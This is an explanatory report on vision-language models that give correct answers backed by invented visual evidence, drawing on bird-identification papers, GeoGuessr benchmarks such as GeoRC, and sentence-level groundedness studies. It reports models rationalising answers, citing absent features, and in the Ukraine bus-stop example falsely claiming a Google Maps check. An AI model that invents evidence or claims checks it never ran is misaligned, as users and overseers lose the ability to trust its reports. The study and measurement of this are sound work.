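# Invented evidence in AI explanations of correct visual judgments

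## What it means to invent evidence for a correct answer

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI system that takes in images and text and produces text. People use VLMs to name the bird in a photograph, read a chart or draft a report on a chest X-ray, and a VLM will usually give reasons for its answer if asked. Sometimes the answer is right but one of the reasons cites something that isn't in the picture. *Generating Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Akata and colleagues, 2016) contains an early example. The paper presents software that explains why a photograph shows one species of bird and not another, and compares it with simpler systems. One of the simpler systems gave the same justification for two photographs of downy woodpeckers: the bird has "a white breast black wings and a red spot on its head". The species was right both times, but the bird in the second photograph has no red spot.

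The red spot is invented evidence, meaning an observation that a system gives to support an answer but that is not in the input. Its source is clear here because the system received only the name of the species, not the photograph, and many downy woodpeckers do have a red spot. A modern VLM also receives the photograph, but it can still produce the same kind of sentence because of the way it generates text.

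### How a VLM produces an answer and an explanation

Most VLMs share a basic design, which Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, set out. A visual encoder, which is a neural network for images, converts the picture into a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers). The VLM puts these in front of the vectors that stand for the words of the question. Each item in the combined sequence, whether it comes from a piece of the picture or a piece of a word, is a token. A large language model then processes the sequence and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the end and runs the model again, until the text is complete. For an image I, a question Q and output tokens w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on, the probability of the whole output is a product of such steps:

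P(w₁, w₂, w₃, … | I, Q) = P(w₁ | I, Q) × P(w₂ | I, Q, w₁) × P(w₃ | I, Q, w₁, w₂) × …

The answer and the explanation are parts of the same output, and *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) notes that they can come in either order. If the answer comes first, the explanation cannot have produced it. The model generates every word of the explanation with the answer already in its input, so the most likely continuation is text that fits the answer, and an explanation written to fit an answer already reached is a rationalisation.

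If a model writes its explanation first, the answer can depend on it, but the model can also go straight from the image and the question to the answer. *Journey Before Destination* (Uppaal, Htut and colleagues, 2025) draws this as two routes. One runs from the model's internal features through the reasoning chain to the answer, and the other runs directly from the features to the answer. The reasoning chain is the text a model writes on the way to an answer or as its account of how it got there. Ordinary training does not remove the direct route. It teaches a model to predict text and often rewards correct final answers, but neither objective compares the explanation with the computation behind the answer.

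Parcalabescu and Frank used Shapley values, a method for dividing the credit for an output among its inputs, to estimate how much the image and the text each contributed to the outputs of four open VLMs. The models had 7 billion parameters each and were released in 2023 and 2024. Text contributed more than the image on every task, but the image's share was significantly larger when a model wrote an explanation than when it gave an answer. This difference was greater for reasoning chains than for explanations written afterwards. The result means that an answer and its explanation can depend on the same image to different degrees. It does not prove that any particular explanation misreports where its answer came from, and the models are small and old.

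### Grounded, faithful and plausible

A claim about the input is grounded if the input supports it. An explanation is faithful if it reports what produced the answer, and plausible if it convinces its readers.

Anyone who has the picture can check whether a claim is grounded, but faithfulness is much harder to establish. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that nobody can judge it by reading the explanation, because that would require already understanding the model, and someone who did would not need the explanation. Human ratings of explanations therefore measure plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation simplifies the process it describes, so it loses information and will be wrong about some inputs.

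Leaving something out is a separate matter again. He and colleagues give the example of a VLM that has to say what time of day a photograph shows. The model answers "noon" and mentions a clock on a building, but never gives the time on the clock, which is the detail that would settle the question. An explanation like this is incomplete. It could be incomplete and still true of the image in every word. (This one is not: it also describes shadows that suggest the sun is at its peak, and the right answer was "afternoon".)

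Terminology in the literature is inconsistent. Uppaal and colleagues use "visual faithfulness" for what this report calls groundedness, and He and colleagues use "Visual Fidelity" for the share of an explanation's details that the image confirms. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) argues that many researchers confuse faithfulness to the input with faithfulness to the model's own decision process. Researchers use "plausible" more consistently. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply it to how an explanation reads as a rationale, whether or not its claims match the image.

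Four short cases show how the terms differ. In each, a VLM correctly names a bird and gives one visible feature as its reason.

A model might correctly identify a western grebe in a photograph and cite its red eye. If the eye is red, and recolouring it brown changes the model's answer, the explanation is grounded because it is true of the photograph, and faithful because the eye's colour affected the answer.

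Suppose the eye is red but the model's answer came from the bird's outline and the water around it. Recolouring the eye would not change the answer. The claim about the eye is grounded but idle, and the explanation is unfaithful. Correct answers may often rest on cues like the outline and the water. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) argues that coarse visual cues, or expectations from text alone, can sustain correct predictions without detailed use of the image. However, the recolouring test can make a real cause look idle. If the eye and the outline were each enough to produce the answer, changing only one of them would leave the answer the same.

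*Grounding Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Hu and colleagues, 2018) gives a real example of a misreading. A bird with a black beak was holding a piece of red fruit, and the paper's system wrote that the beak was red. The claim is ungrounded because the beak is in the picture but its description is wrong. Yet a VLM that made this error could still be entirely faithful, if it misread the beak as red and chose the species on that basis.

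The woodpecker's red spot is invented because the photograph shows no spot of any colour that the sentence could be misdescribing. Citing it is also certainly unfaithful, since the system had the species name before it began writing. Unfaithfulness is harder to judge with a VLM. The model might have falsely detected a spot and used it to identify the bird, and the explanation would read the same whether or not it had. All four explanations could be equally plausible to someone without the picture.

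Misreading an image is sometimes hard to distinguish from inventing evidence, and many studies do not separate the two. Uppaal and colleagues examine perception steps, the sentences in a reasoning chain that are presented as descriptions of the image, and mark a step as unfaithful if it contains "hallucinated or incorrect visual details". One of their sample chains counts five particles in one solution and four in another, and the annotation marks one count as wrong. This is a misreading, because the particles exist. A rate based on these labels includes both misreadings and inventions, so the rate of invention alone is lower.

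### The rate among correct answers

As a working definition, a model's judgement is intuitive if the model answers correctly when asked for the answer alone. If a model can name the grebe without writing anything else, then a false observation in its later explanation was not necessary for the right answer. Some benchmarks already test models this way. In *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?*, for example, Rayeed, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran 18 VLMs on biological images with no reasoning chain. However, a model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time, so one correct answer is weak evidence of a judgement. Some models trained to reason also write a chain whatever the prompt, as Uppaal and colleagues observe, so they are hard to test this way.

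Whether an answer is right and whether its explanation is grounded are separate questions, and every combination occurs.

| | Explanation grounded | Explanation not grounded |
|---|---|---|
| Answer right | A western grebe, with a red eye that is in the photograph | A downy woodpecker, with a red spot that is not |
| Answer wrong | An accurate description of the picture, followed by a mistake in the logic | "Noon" for an afternoon photograph, with shadows from a sun at its peak |

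Accuracy scores count correct answers without checking the evidence given for them. *Composition, Not Conversation* (Teja, Khan and colleagues, 2026) scored both the answers and the evidence. It split scenes into layers, mostly one per object, and required models to name the layers that supported each answer. Its "joint accuracy" counts an answer only if the cited layers are also right. As questions required more evidence, models' ability to cite the right layers fell much faster than their accuracy. A wrong citation in this test points to the wrong part of a real scene, so it is not an invention, but it shows how much accuracy scores can miss.

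The quantity of interest is the rate among correct answers: the share of correct answers whose explanation contains at least one invented observation.

P(invented evidence | correct answer) = (correct answers with at least one invented observation) ÷ (all correct answers)

The probability that a correct answer comes with a false claim is easily confused with the probability that a reasoning chain containing a false claim reaches a correct answer. *Trace, Verify, and Correct* (2026) reports the second for one 8-billion-parameter model on spatial questions. Chains with at least one claim that the image contradicts reached the right answer 34.41% of the time, against 51.10% for chains in which the image supports every claim. Calculating the first probability also requires knowing how common the faulty chains are. If half of all chains were faulty and the other half fully supported, about 40%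 of the correct answers would come with a contradicted claim. If one chain in ten were faulty and the rest fully supported, the figure would be about 7%.

### Counting claims and counting explanations

The rate of false evidence can be several times higher when counted per explanation than per claim. Suppose 3% of a model's claims about images are false, a typical explanation makes eight claims, and errors are independent. The chance that all eight claims are true is 0.97⁸, or about 0.78, so about 22% of explanations contain a false claim. With three claims per explanation the figure is 9%, and with twenty it is 46%. A developer could therefore cut the rate per explanation by more than half by shortening explanations from eight claims to three, without improving the model's vision.

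Independence is a convenient assumption but probably a poor one, because one mistake about a picture tends to lead to others. In a study by Uppaal and colleagues, two people annotated 300 reasoning chains from a 7-billion-parameter model. They found an average of just over three perception steps per chain, of which 0.6 were ungrounded, or about 18% of steps. The worst chain had eight ungrounded steps. With that average, 60% of the chains would be affected if none had more than one ungrounded step, but only 7.5% would be if the ungrounded steps came in clumps of eight. Both cases have the same rate per step, so a reader who wants to know how often an explanation will mislead needs the rate per explanation.

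### The bird explanations of 2016 and 2018

Hendricks and colleagues encountered the problem of invented evidence before today's VLMs existed. Their 2016 paper distinguishes introspective explanations, which describe how a system reached its output, from justifications, which describe how the visible evidence fits that output. They aimed to generate justifications rather than faithful accounts of the system's process, because they thought justifications would be more useful to people who are not experts in computer vision.

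The study used a public collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 North American bird species. The image features came from a classifier that named the species correctly 84% of the time. A second network used those features and the predicted species to write a sentence one word at a time. It was trained with one reward for matching descriptions that people had written of the same photograph, and another for writing sentences from which a separate text classifier could recover the species. The text classifier received only the sentence, so mentioning a feature typical of the species could earn the second reward whether or not the feature was visible. Only the reward for matching human descriptions tied the sentence to what was visible in the photograph.

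The system that knew only the species name scored slightly higher on overlap with people's descriptions of each photograph than a system that had only the photograph, which Hendricks and colleagues called surprising. Two experienced bird watchers who ranked explanations for 91 images also ranked the name-only system higher, at an average of 2.92 out of 5 against 3.11 (lower is better). Explanations written without the photograph can evidently pass for good ones, even with experts. In another test, the researchers kept the photograph and changed the species label. Given the label "painted bunting", a very colourful bird, the full system described colours that were absent from photographs of a cliff swallow and a Baltimore oriole. The image still had some influence, since the red and yellow the system gave the oriole were close to the bird's real yellow-orange.

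The 2018 paper notes that explanations may mention attributes that are typical of the class but not visible in the image. To address this, the researchers built a "phrase-critic". For each photograph, the older system generated 100 candidate sentences. Software split each sentence into phrases such as "red beak", and a second model found the image region that best matched each phrase. The critic then scored the whole sentence, and the system kept the best of the reasonably fluent ones. The researchers trained the critic to score false sentences lower by changing a detail in true ones, such as turning a red head into a black one.

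Crowd workers then checked the phrases against 2,000 photographs, and the results are a real example of the arithmetic of eight claims. For the older system, 76.64% of phrases were correct, but only 52.10% of sentences were correct in every phrase. The phrase-critic raised the share of correct phrases only slightly, to 77.96%, but it raised the share of fully correct sentences by almost ten percentage points, to 61.97%, which removed about a fifth of the faulty explanations. (The running text of the paper gives slightly lower figures for sentences, with a gap of about eight points.)

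Rayeed and colleagues used the same photographs in the part of their 2026 benchmark that tests visible traits, which they treat as a different skill from naming the species. *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (2026) gives results for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which newer models have long since surpassed. It identified the colours of body parts correctly 47.22% of the time on average, and the colour of the wings 29.21% of the time. When a model with that record names a species correctly and cites the wing colour as its reason, it may still have the wing colour wrong.

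## Locating photographs: the right country and road signs that are not there

GeoGuessr is an online game in which players see a Google Street View scene and mark on a map where they think it is. Strong players rely on visible clues such as road markings, utility poles, soil and the language on signs. VLMs now also play the game well and list clues when asked. Photo location is a convenient test of their explanations because anyone can check the answer, most of the explanation consists of claims about the picture, and expert players can explain the same scenes for comparison.

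### OpenAI's o3 and a Californian beach

In April 2025 the journalist Kelsey Piper gave a photograph of a beach to o3, a model that OpenAI had released about two weeks earlier. o3 correctly identified it as Marina State Beach in Monterey, California. The blogger Scott Alexander recounts the case in Astral Codex Ten's *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius*, and he thought o3's explanation was much weaker than its answer. o3 cited tan sand that matched "many California state-park beaches", medium surf, sparse dunes, a kite with an American-style design and frequent winter overcast. Those observations suggest California, but they aren't enough to identify a particular beach.

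Weak clues can identify a place if there are enough of them and they are independent. Five independent clues that each fit one beach in five would all fit only about one beach in 3,000. But sand colour, surf and winter cloud tend to go together along a coast, so once the first clue has suggested California, the others narrow the search very little. Unless o3 made a lucky guess, something else probably helped it choose Marina. That would make the explanation incomplete, and perhaps unfaithful, but it isn't evidence of invention, because the sand and sky could look exactly as o3 described them.

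Some readers suspected that o3 had read hidden data in the image file, remembered where Piper lived or traced her internet address. Alexander therefore ran his own tests with one Street View scene and several personal photographs that were not online. He took a screenshot of each picture to remove the hidden data, and mirrored it to make matching harder.

| Photograph | o3's first guess | True location |
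|---|---|---|
| A flat, empty plain | Llano Estacado, at a point in Texas | The same region, about 110 miles from that point |
| Rocks and the flag of an imaginary country | Nepal, just north-east of Gorak Shep | The trail from Gorak Shep to Kala Pattar, Nepal |
| A dormitory room | Ohio State University, offered as a typical example | Sonoma State University, California |
| A close-up of a lawn | The Pacific Northwest | Westland, Michigan |
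| A close-up of a brown river | The Ganges near Varanasi | The Mekong in Thailand |
| A suburban house | Richfield, Minnesota | Westland, Michigan |

The river photograph offers rare evidence that a stated reason affected the answer. o3 ranked the Mekong fourth, and its stated reason was that upstream dams had recently turned the lower river from brown to blue-green. When Alexander repeated the test and added that the photograph was from 2008, o3 ranked the Mekong first, though it still chose the wrong stretch. This is the change we would expect if the stated reason had influenced the ranking, but a single repeat can't rule out chance.

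Alexander's *Highlights From The Comments On AI Geoguessr*, on Astral Codex Ten, collects mixed results from readers who tried their own pictures. One reader tested o3 on ten photographs. It identified the exact resort in Costa Rica and came within a kilometre in Jerusalem, but it placed a photograph of central Illinois in Japan and one of Buffalo, New York, in South Wales. The reader concluded that o3 did best on tourist destinations, which Alexander found the most useful rule of thumb.

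If the rule is right, some of o3's success comes from knowing where people tend to take photographs. Another reader suggested that this explained the Nepal answer, since someone who plants a flag among high mountain rocks is quite likely to be near Everest. Alexander doubted it, because o3's reasoning referred to the trail and not to the base camp. Still, the same kind of expectation could lead o3 to choose Marina over a similar but less visited beach, and a list of visible features would omit that reason.

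A user's own words can also determine the answer. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *GeoContext*, told five VLMs that a photograph came from "near" some real place up to six kilometres away. When the picture contained few clues to its location, the median error was as large as the distance to the place in the hint, so the models were in effect repeating the hint. The study scored only locations, but an explanation that attributed such an answer to architecture or street signs would be unfaithful, even if it described them accurately. False information does not always mislead a model. In a test described by Willison (2025), the GeoGuessr player Sam Patterson put false GPS coordinates in the image files, and o3 detected that coordinates in Bangkok did not fit a scene from the Andes.

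### GeoRC: 800 explanations by expert players

In *GeoRC*, Talreja, Diao and colleagues (2026) compared VLMs with experts more systematically. Three GeoGuessr players, all members of the research team, wrote 800 reasoning chains for 500 Street View scenes. One was Radu Casapu, the 2025 world champion, and the other two ranked in the top 0.01% of players. All three wrote about the same 150 scenes and divided the other 350 among themselves. Their instructions were to give clues that help tell places apart and the regions where each clue occurs. One example was a short bollard with a vertical reflector and a black cap, found in Austria and the former Yugoslav countries.

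The researchers showed the VLMs a scene and asked them to guess the country and city and list the evidence. The prompt also named clues to look for, including lane markings, bollards, soil and visible language. Naming these clues might encourage a model to mention a bollard or sign even when there is none, but the researchers used the same prompt throughout, so the effect is unknown.

A judge model, meaning a second model that checks the first one's claims, then compared each explanation with an expert's chain for the same scene. It gave every statement in the VLM's explanation a score from 0 to 100 for how well it matched anything in the expert's chain. The average of these scores is the precision. The judge also scored every statement by the expert against the VLM's explanation, and that average is the recall. The F1 score combines the two:

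F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose an expert lists three clues and a VLM lists two, one of which matches an expert's clue exactly and the other doesn't match any at all. Precision is 50, recall is 33 and F1 is 40. Low precision means the VLM made points the expert did not, and low recall means it missed points the expert made. Two statements score zero if they have nothing in common except the country they indicate.

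Three sets of artificial explanations provide reference points for the scale. Chains that experts had written about other places scored 1.9, and paraphrases of the best expert's chains scored 97.9. A language model that was given the country and city but no photograph had to guess what the scene might contain, and its explanations scored 18.1.

| Source of the explanation | Correct country (%) | Precision | Recall | F1 |
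|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 90.0–97.3 | 55.1 | 65.4 | 56.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 77.8 | 46.2 | 47.6 | 43.7 |
| GPT-5 | 88.4 | 49.7 | 42.1 | 42.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.4 | 52.2 | 38.2 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.4 | 24.0 | 48.3 | 29.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 64.0 | 23.6 | 35.6 | 25.2 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 58.4 | 22.3 | 36.9 | 24.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 64.4 | 26.8 | 25.2 | 22.4 |
| Language model with the location but no image | not applicable | 27.9 | 20.1 | 18.1 |

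(The F1 figures are lower than the formula gives for the average precision and recall, presumably because the researchers calculated F1 for each chain and then took the average.)

Gemini 3 Pro named the right country about as often as the weakest of the three experts, but its explanations scored 16 points below the experts' average. GPT-4.1's explanations had the highest F1 of any VLM's, although it was well behind GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro at naming the country. Among these large models, the ones that named the country more accurately did not give better explanations, at least by GeoRC's measure.

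The small open models did little better than the text written without a photograph, and all four had lower precision. Talreja and colleagues take this as a sign that the small models get very little from the image. The comparison is a bit unfair, since the language model always had the right location, while the small models named the wrong country for 31% to 42% of scenes. It still shows that much of an expert's list can come from a place name alone. The same was true of the 2016 bird system that received only the species name.

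### The bus stop in Ukraine

In one example from the paper, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly placed a scene in Ukraine but invented evidence for its answer. It reported faint, blurry Cyrillic script on a bus stop and used this to narrow the search to countries with that alphabet. It then read six letters as the start of "Zolotonosha", a town in central Ukraine. Finally, it wrote that a Google Maps search "confirms this exact location", which it gave as a street in a village south of the town.

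Talreja and colleagues use the case to illustrate what they call hallucination and false tool use. The lettering is not in the photograph, yet the explanation became more specific and more confident at every step, from script that was hard to see to a town and then a street. The paper gives only the country as the true location, so the street may well be wrong.

The false claim about Google Maps describes what the model did rather than what the picture shows. The VLMs in the study had no tools, so this part of the explanation is certainly unfaithful. It is harder to tell whether the claim about the lettering is also unfaithful. Gemini might have falsely detected Cyrillic script and relied on it, or it might have recognised Ukraine from the road and the landscape and added the script to its explanation afterwards. Erasing the bus stop from the picture and asking again would help to distinguish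 between these possibilities.

Some models do have tools, so a reader can't dismiss every claim of this kind. Willison watched o3 spend several minutes cropping and enlarging parts of a photograph before it answered. Yet the long prompt that Piper used with o3 contains a warning that the model tends to imagine it has checked satellite images. (In *The famous o3 "GeoGuessr" prompt did not work*, Goedecke later disputed that the prompt improved o3's guesses.) A reader needs the log of the model's tool use to find out which checks took place.

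The paper's category of hallucination also includes some misreadings. In a photograph from India, for instance, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified a distant industrial complex as a particular sugar factory in Egypt, and its answer about the location was also wrong.

### Omission or invention

Talreja and colleagues attribute the gap between VLMs and experts to hallucinations, clues assigned to the wrong country, irrelevant statements and a failure to notice small details. The best models' scores suggest that their main fault is missing details. Gemini 3 Pro's precision was only 3 points below the experts', but its recall was 27 points below.

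Swapping the two chains in a comparison swaps precision and recall, so the experts' scores of 55 and 65 depend on whose chain the researchers treated as the candidate. Averaging the two directions gives the experts about 60 on both measures. Gemini 3 Pro then trails the experts by 8 points on precision and 22 on recall, so omission still accounts for most of the gap.

In the paper's examples of omission, VLMs failed to mention small features, such as yellow and black stripes at the ends of a bridge in Panama and distant snow poles beside a road in Norway. Talreja and colleagues suspect that such details disappear when the software shrinks the image. In one test, they reduced a photograph from 2880 × 1546 pixels to 256 × 256, and Gemma 3 changed its guess from North Dakota to Kharkiv in Ukraine. It cited overhead power lines both times. These were real, but they can't have helped much to distinguish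 the two places.

Differences in the set-up may explain some of the gap. The experts occasionally used the game's compass, which the VLMs did not have, and some of their clues were about the Street View car or the quality of its camera. The experts' scores also come from the 150 shared scenes, while the VLMs' scores come from all 500.

More seriously, precision does not measure whether a claim is true of the photograph, because the judge model saw only the two texts. A VLM gets no credit for correctly mentioning a red roof that the expert left out, and it may get full credit for inventing a wooden pole if the expert mentioned a real one. Gemini 3 Pro's precision of 52 therefore doesn't mean that 48% of its claims were false. The experts scored about the same against one another, and it is unlikely that nearly half of what they wrote was false.

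The researchers tried a judge model that saw the photograph and checked each claim against it. Its scores correlated at 0.50 with the experts' grades, compared with 0.69 for the judge that saw only text, so they chose the text-only judge. But the experts, like that judge, had graded by comparing one list with another, so a judge that deducted points for false claims was bound to disagree with them some of the time.

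For these reasons, GeoRC cannot provide the rate of invented evidence among correct answers. Gemini 3 Pro named the right country for 452 of the 500 scenes. Finding the rate would require checking its claims about those 452 photographs and counting the explanations with at least one invention. The paper describes inventions as widespread but does not count them, and its examples come from explanations with low scores.

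### Whether the experts' explanations are faithful

GeoRC treats the experts' reasoning chains as the standard, but experts may not know how they reached their own answers. Psychologists have found that people rationalise too, and GeoGuessr players sometimes admit that they cannot explain a guess. Astral Codex Ten mentions a video in which Trevor Rainbolt, a famous player, says he could "never explain" how he got one location. GeoRC told the experts to follow their actual thought process, but also to prefer descriptions that a non-expert could verify. These instructions may conflict, because the clue that is easiest to describe may not be the one that decided the guess.

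This is a strong objection to using GeoRC to test faithfulness, because agreement with an expert's rationalisation would be weak evidence of how either the expert or the VLM found the answer. The objection matters much less for groundedness. If a double yellow line is in the photograph and helps distinguish one country from another, it is good evidence whether or not the expert was thinking of it at the time.

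Talreja and colleagues call the VLMs' explanations rationalisations, since the models tend to state the location first and defend it afterwards. That order is weak evidence of rationalisation, because the prompt asked for the location before the evidence. Some of these models also reason at length before writing the text the user sees, and the clues could have influenced the answer at that stage.

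### EarthWhere's thinking score

*Where on Earth?* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) scores explanations another way, by comparing them with the clues that people used. Its benchmark, EarthWhere, includes 310 images from online videos in which people work out a location step by step. The researchers extracted the visual clues that these people used, and volunteers checked them against the images, leaving 861. A model's "thinking score" depends on how many of these clues its reasoning chain uses and how much weight each clue has. The weights come from Shapley values, the method that Parcalabescu and Frank used to compare images with text. Here, a judge model estimates how good an answer each possible combination of clues would allow.

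The score measures recall, so it doesn't penalize invented clues. Suppose a photograph has three clues with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. A chain that uses the first two clues scores 0.8, even if it also cites five road signs that aren't there.

Low scores are also hard to interpret. On the text-answer questions from YouTube, without web search, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 gave almost equally good answers (79.6% and 78.9%), but their thinking scores were 0.76 and 0.50. Qian and colleagues point out that GPT-5 shows users only a summary of its reasoning. It may have used clues that the summary left out, in which case the lower score reflects incomplete reporting rather than worse reasoning.

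Qian and colleagues also compare thinking scores with answer scores across questions, and treat a higher correlation as a sign of more faithful reasoning. The correlations ranged from 0.12 to 0.39, so even the strongest accounts for only about 15% of the variation in answer scores. Even a high correlation wouldn't show that the reasoning was faithful, because large, clear signs in a photograph make it easier both to name the place and to list the clues, even if the list had no influence on the answer.

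### Results for later models

In *Skill-Conditioned Visual Geolocation for Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026) present GeoSkill, a system that gives a VLM a library of written rules about geographic clues. They report that it achieves an F1 of 60.3 on GeoRC, higher than the experts' 56.7. They describe the score as a measure of "reasoning faithfulness", although it measures agreement with the experts' reasoning chains.

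The result is probably not comparable with the original ones. Yang and colleagues report a score of 48.9 for GeoCLIP, which matches photographs to coordinates and writes no explanation, and that is higher than any VLM's score in the GeoRC paper. Without the library, Yang and colleagues' own VLM scored 56.9, about level with the experts, although it placed only 24% of scenes within 200 kilometres. The library also started from rules the system had extracted from champion players' chains, so GeoSkill may match the experts partly because it has learned which clues they like to mention.

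*Locatability-Guided Adaptive Reasoning for Image Geo-Localization with Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a training method that checks explanations against the image. Software extracts the objects that an explanation names, and an object detector scores its confidence that each one is in the photograph. The reward is the average confidence multiplied by the overlap between the named objects and those in a reference explanation. Naming a bollard that isn't in the photograph therefore lowers the reward. But the detector looks for objects, so the method may do little to stop an explanation from inventing lettering on a real bus stop.

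Newer models have come close to the best players at finding locations. *GeoGuesser Bench* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) let 23 VLMs turn, zoom and move through Street View scenes. On 42 rounds from world championship finals, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 4,352 points out of 5,000, while the better finalist in each round averaged 4,770. Claude scored 4,646 when the researchers stopped it from moving, and it typically looked at less than a third of the surrounding view. The instructions asked for a brief justification with each answer, but the benchmark scores only the answers. Mao and colleagues looked for invented landmarks, among other vision failures, only in failed attempts by four of the models. A justification that cited an invented landmark for a correct location would not be counted.

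## Everyday photographs, charts and documents: explanations checked claim by claim

GeoRC and EarthWhere compare explanations with what people wrote or noticed, so their results don't show how often an explanation describes something that is not in the picture. Measuring that requires checking each claim against the picture itself. Researchers have done this with captions since 2018, and more recently with reasoning chains, explanations of charts and citations in long documents.

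### What the older benchmarks count

Much of this research builds on four hallucination benchmarks, CHAIR, POPE, AMBER and HallusionBench. According to *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026), most earlier studies of groundedness tested for descriptions of visual content that does not exist, as CHAIR and POPE do.

Rohrbach and colleagues introduced CHAIR in 2018 to score image captions. Software finds the objects that a caption names and compares them with a list of the objects in the photograph. The benchmark then reports two rates:

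Rate per mention = (mentions of absent objects) ÷ (all mentions of objects)

Rate per caption = (captions that name at least one absent object) ÷ (all captions)

Suppose a photograph shows a dog and a book on a sofa, and a model writes, "A dog lies on a sofa beside a book and a remote control." There is no remote control, so one of the four objects mentioned is false and the error rate per mention is 25%. The error rate per caption, however, counts the whole caption as faulty.

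POPE, which Li and colleagues published in 2023, consists of yes-or-no questions about single objects. Some questions deliberately name absent objects that often appear with the ones in the picture. For a photograph of a table with a plate and a knife but no fork, a typical question would be "Is there a fork in the image?" A model that relies on what usually lies next to a plate and a knife will wrongly answer "yes".

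AMBER (2023) uses both captions and yes-or-no questions, some of them about the attributes of objects or the relations between them. HallusionBench (2024) includes charts, maps and optical illusions. Its developers altered some of the pictures so that the right answer changed, which catches models that answer from memory.

CHAIR, POPE, HallusionBench and AMBER do not measure how often correct answers come with invented evidence. CHAIR scores captions, which don't answer a question, so it has no correct answers to count. POPE and HallusionBench score only the answer. If a model correctly answers that there is no fork and adds that the knife has a wooden handle, it gets full marks even if the handle is not wooden. AMBER scores both captions and answers, but the captions are not reasons for the answers. Uppaal and colleagues add that caption tests usually check only objects, and that they first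 need a list of everything in the picture.

Most published scores on these benchmarks describe models that newer ones have replaced, and even a current score measures only whether the answers are correct, not whether the explanations are. In tests by Uppaal and colleagues, ThinkLite-VL, a model with 7 billion parameters, answered 55.3% of HallusionBench questions correctly. Of the sentences it wrote describing the images as it worked toward its answers, 22.0% were false.

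### Splitting a reasoning chain into steps

The second number comes from a judge model that grades the reasoning chain sentence by sentence. Given the image, the question and the chain, the judge first describes the image briefly, which is meant to make it rely on this picture rather than on what such pictures usually show. It then separates perception steps, such as "There is a woman in the image", from reasoning steps, such as "so the answer must be B".

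The judge grades only the perception steps, and "unfaithful" again means ungrounded. The main measure is the Unfaithful Perception Rate:

Unfaithful Perception Rate = (ungrounded perception steps) ÷ (all perception steps)

Uppaal and colleagues calculate this over a whole dataset, so a chain with ten perception steps counts for more than a chain with two. Some inventions may also go uncounted, because the judge's instructions classify any inference beyond direct description as reasoning. If a model writes that some people "must be waiting for the bus", the judge may treat this as an inference and never check whether there is a bus stop.

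The study tested four models of about 7 billion parameters, all made by further training the same VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to reason. The questions came from three multiple-choice tests of perception: 2,200 from MMEvalPro, 1,000 from HallusionBench and 300 from MMVP.

| Model | Test | Correct answers (%) | Ungrounded perception steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkLite-VL | MMEvalPro | 78.7 | 13.4 |
| ThinkLite-VL | HallusionBench | 55.3 | 22.0 |
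| ThinkLite-VL | MMVP | 35.0 | 8.4 |
| OpenVLThinker | MMVP | 50.7 | 11.8 |
| Ocean-R1 | MMVP | 41.3 | 8.2 |
| MM-Eureka | MMVP | 30.7 | 6.9 |

(These are the results before the researchers applied a repair method, which lowered the rate of ungrounded steps in every case.)

Accuracy is a poor guide to groundedness in this table. ThinkLite-VL wrote the fewest false descriptions on the test where it got the fewest answers right. On MMVP, the most accurate of the four models had the highest rate of false steps and the least accurate had the lowest. However, four models is a small sample, and three of them scored well below half on MMVP, where each question has two options and guessing should be right half the time. Something other than vision, such as answers in the wrong format, may have lowered their scores.

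### How closely the judge agrees with people

Uppaal and colleagues tested candidate judges on the 300 annotated chains mentioned earlier. ThinkLite-VL had written these chains for 100 university-level questions, 100 school science questions and 100 mathematics questions with figures. Each judge counted the perception steps and the ungrounded steps in each chain, as two annotators from the research team had done. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when two sets of ratings match perfectly, and regarded anything above 0.6 as acceptable.

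The best judge, Claude 4 Sonnet, scored 0.93 for agreement with people on the number of perception steps and 0.69 on the number of ungrounded ones. On ungrounded steps, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the open model Qwen2.5-VL-72B both scored 0.66, and the older LLaVA-NeXT scored 0.45. Claude 4 Sonnet's score fell slightly, to 0.66, when it didn't describe the image first, and to 0.65 when it described the image and also justified its labels. Its agreement with people was lowest on school science, at 0.56.

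The correlation of 0.69 is limited evidence that the judge agrees with people, because it compares the number of ungrounded steps in each chain, not the labels of individual sentences. If people flagged the third sentence of a chain and the judge flagged the fourth, their counts would still match. This form of the correlation also ignores constant differences, so a judge that counted exactly one false step too many in every chain would score 1. The judge is therefore better for comparing the number of false steps in different sets of chains than for measuring the exact rate or deciding whether a particular sentence is true. The people who did the counting also designed the method, though they had no obvious way to favour one judge over another.

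### One correct answer in ten, and nearly half of the wrong ones

Uppaal and colleagues also sorted responses by whether the answer was right and whether the reasoning chain was grounded. The answer was right in 80.5% of responses and wrong in 19.4%. Right answers with an ungrounded chain made up 7.8% of all responses, and wrong answers with an ungrounded chain made up 8.8%.

| | Grounded chain (% of all responses) | Ungrounded chain (% of all responses) | Share of the row that is ungrounded |
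|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 72.7 | 7.8 | 9.7% |
| Wrong answer | 10.6 | 8.8 | 45.4% |

About one in ten correct answers therefore came with a false description of the image. The labels also cover misreadings, so the rate of invented evidence alone is probably lower.

The caption to these figures doesn't give the model or the dataset. The responses probably came from ThinkLite-VL or a similar model answering MMEvalPro questions, because the 80.5% accuracy is close to ThinkLite-VL's 78.7% on that dataset and far above every other score in the earlier table. The rate is best read as an estimate for one small model from 2025 on fairly easy questions.

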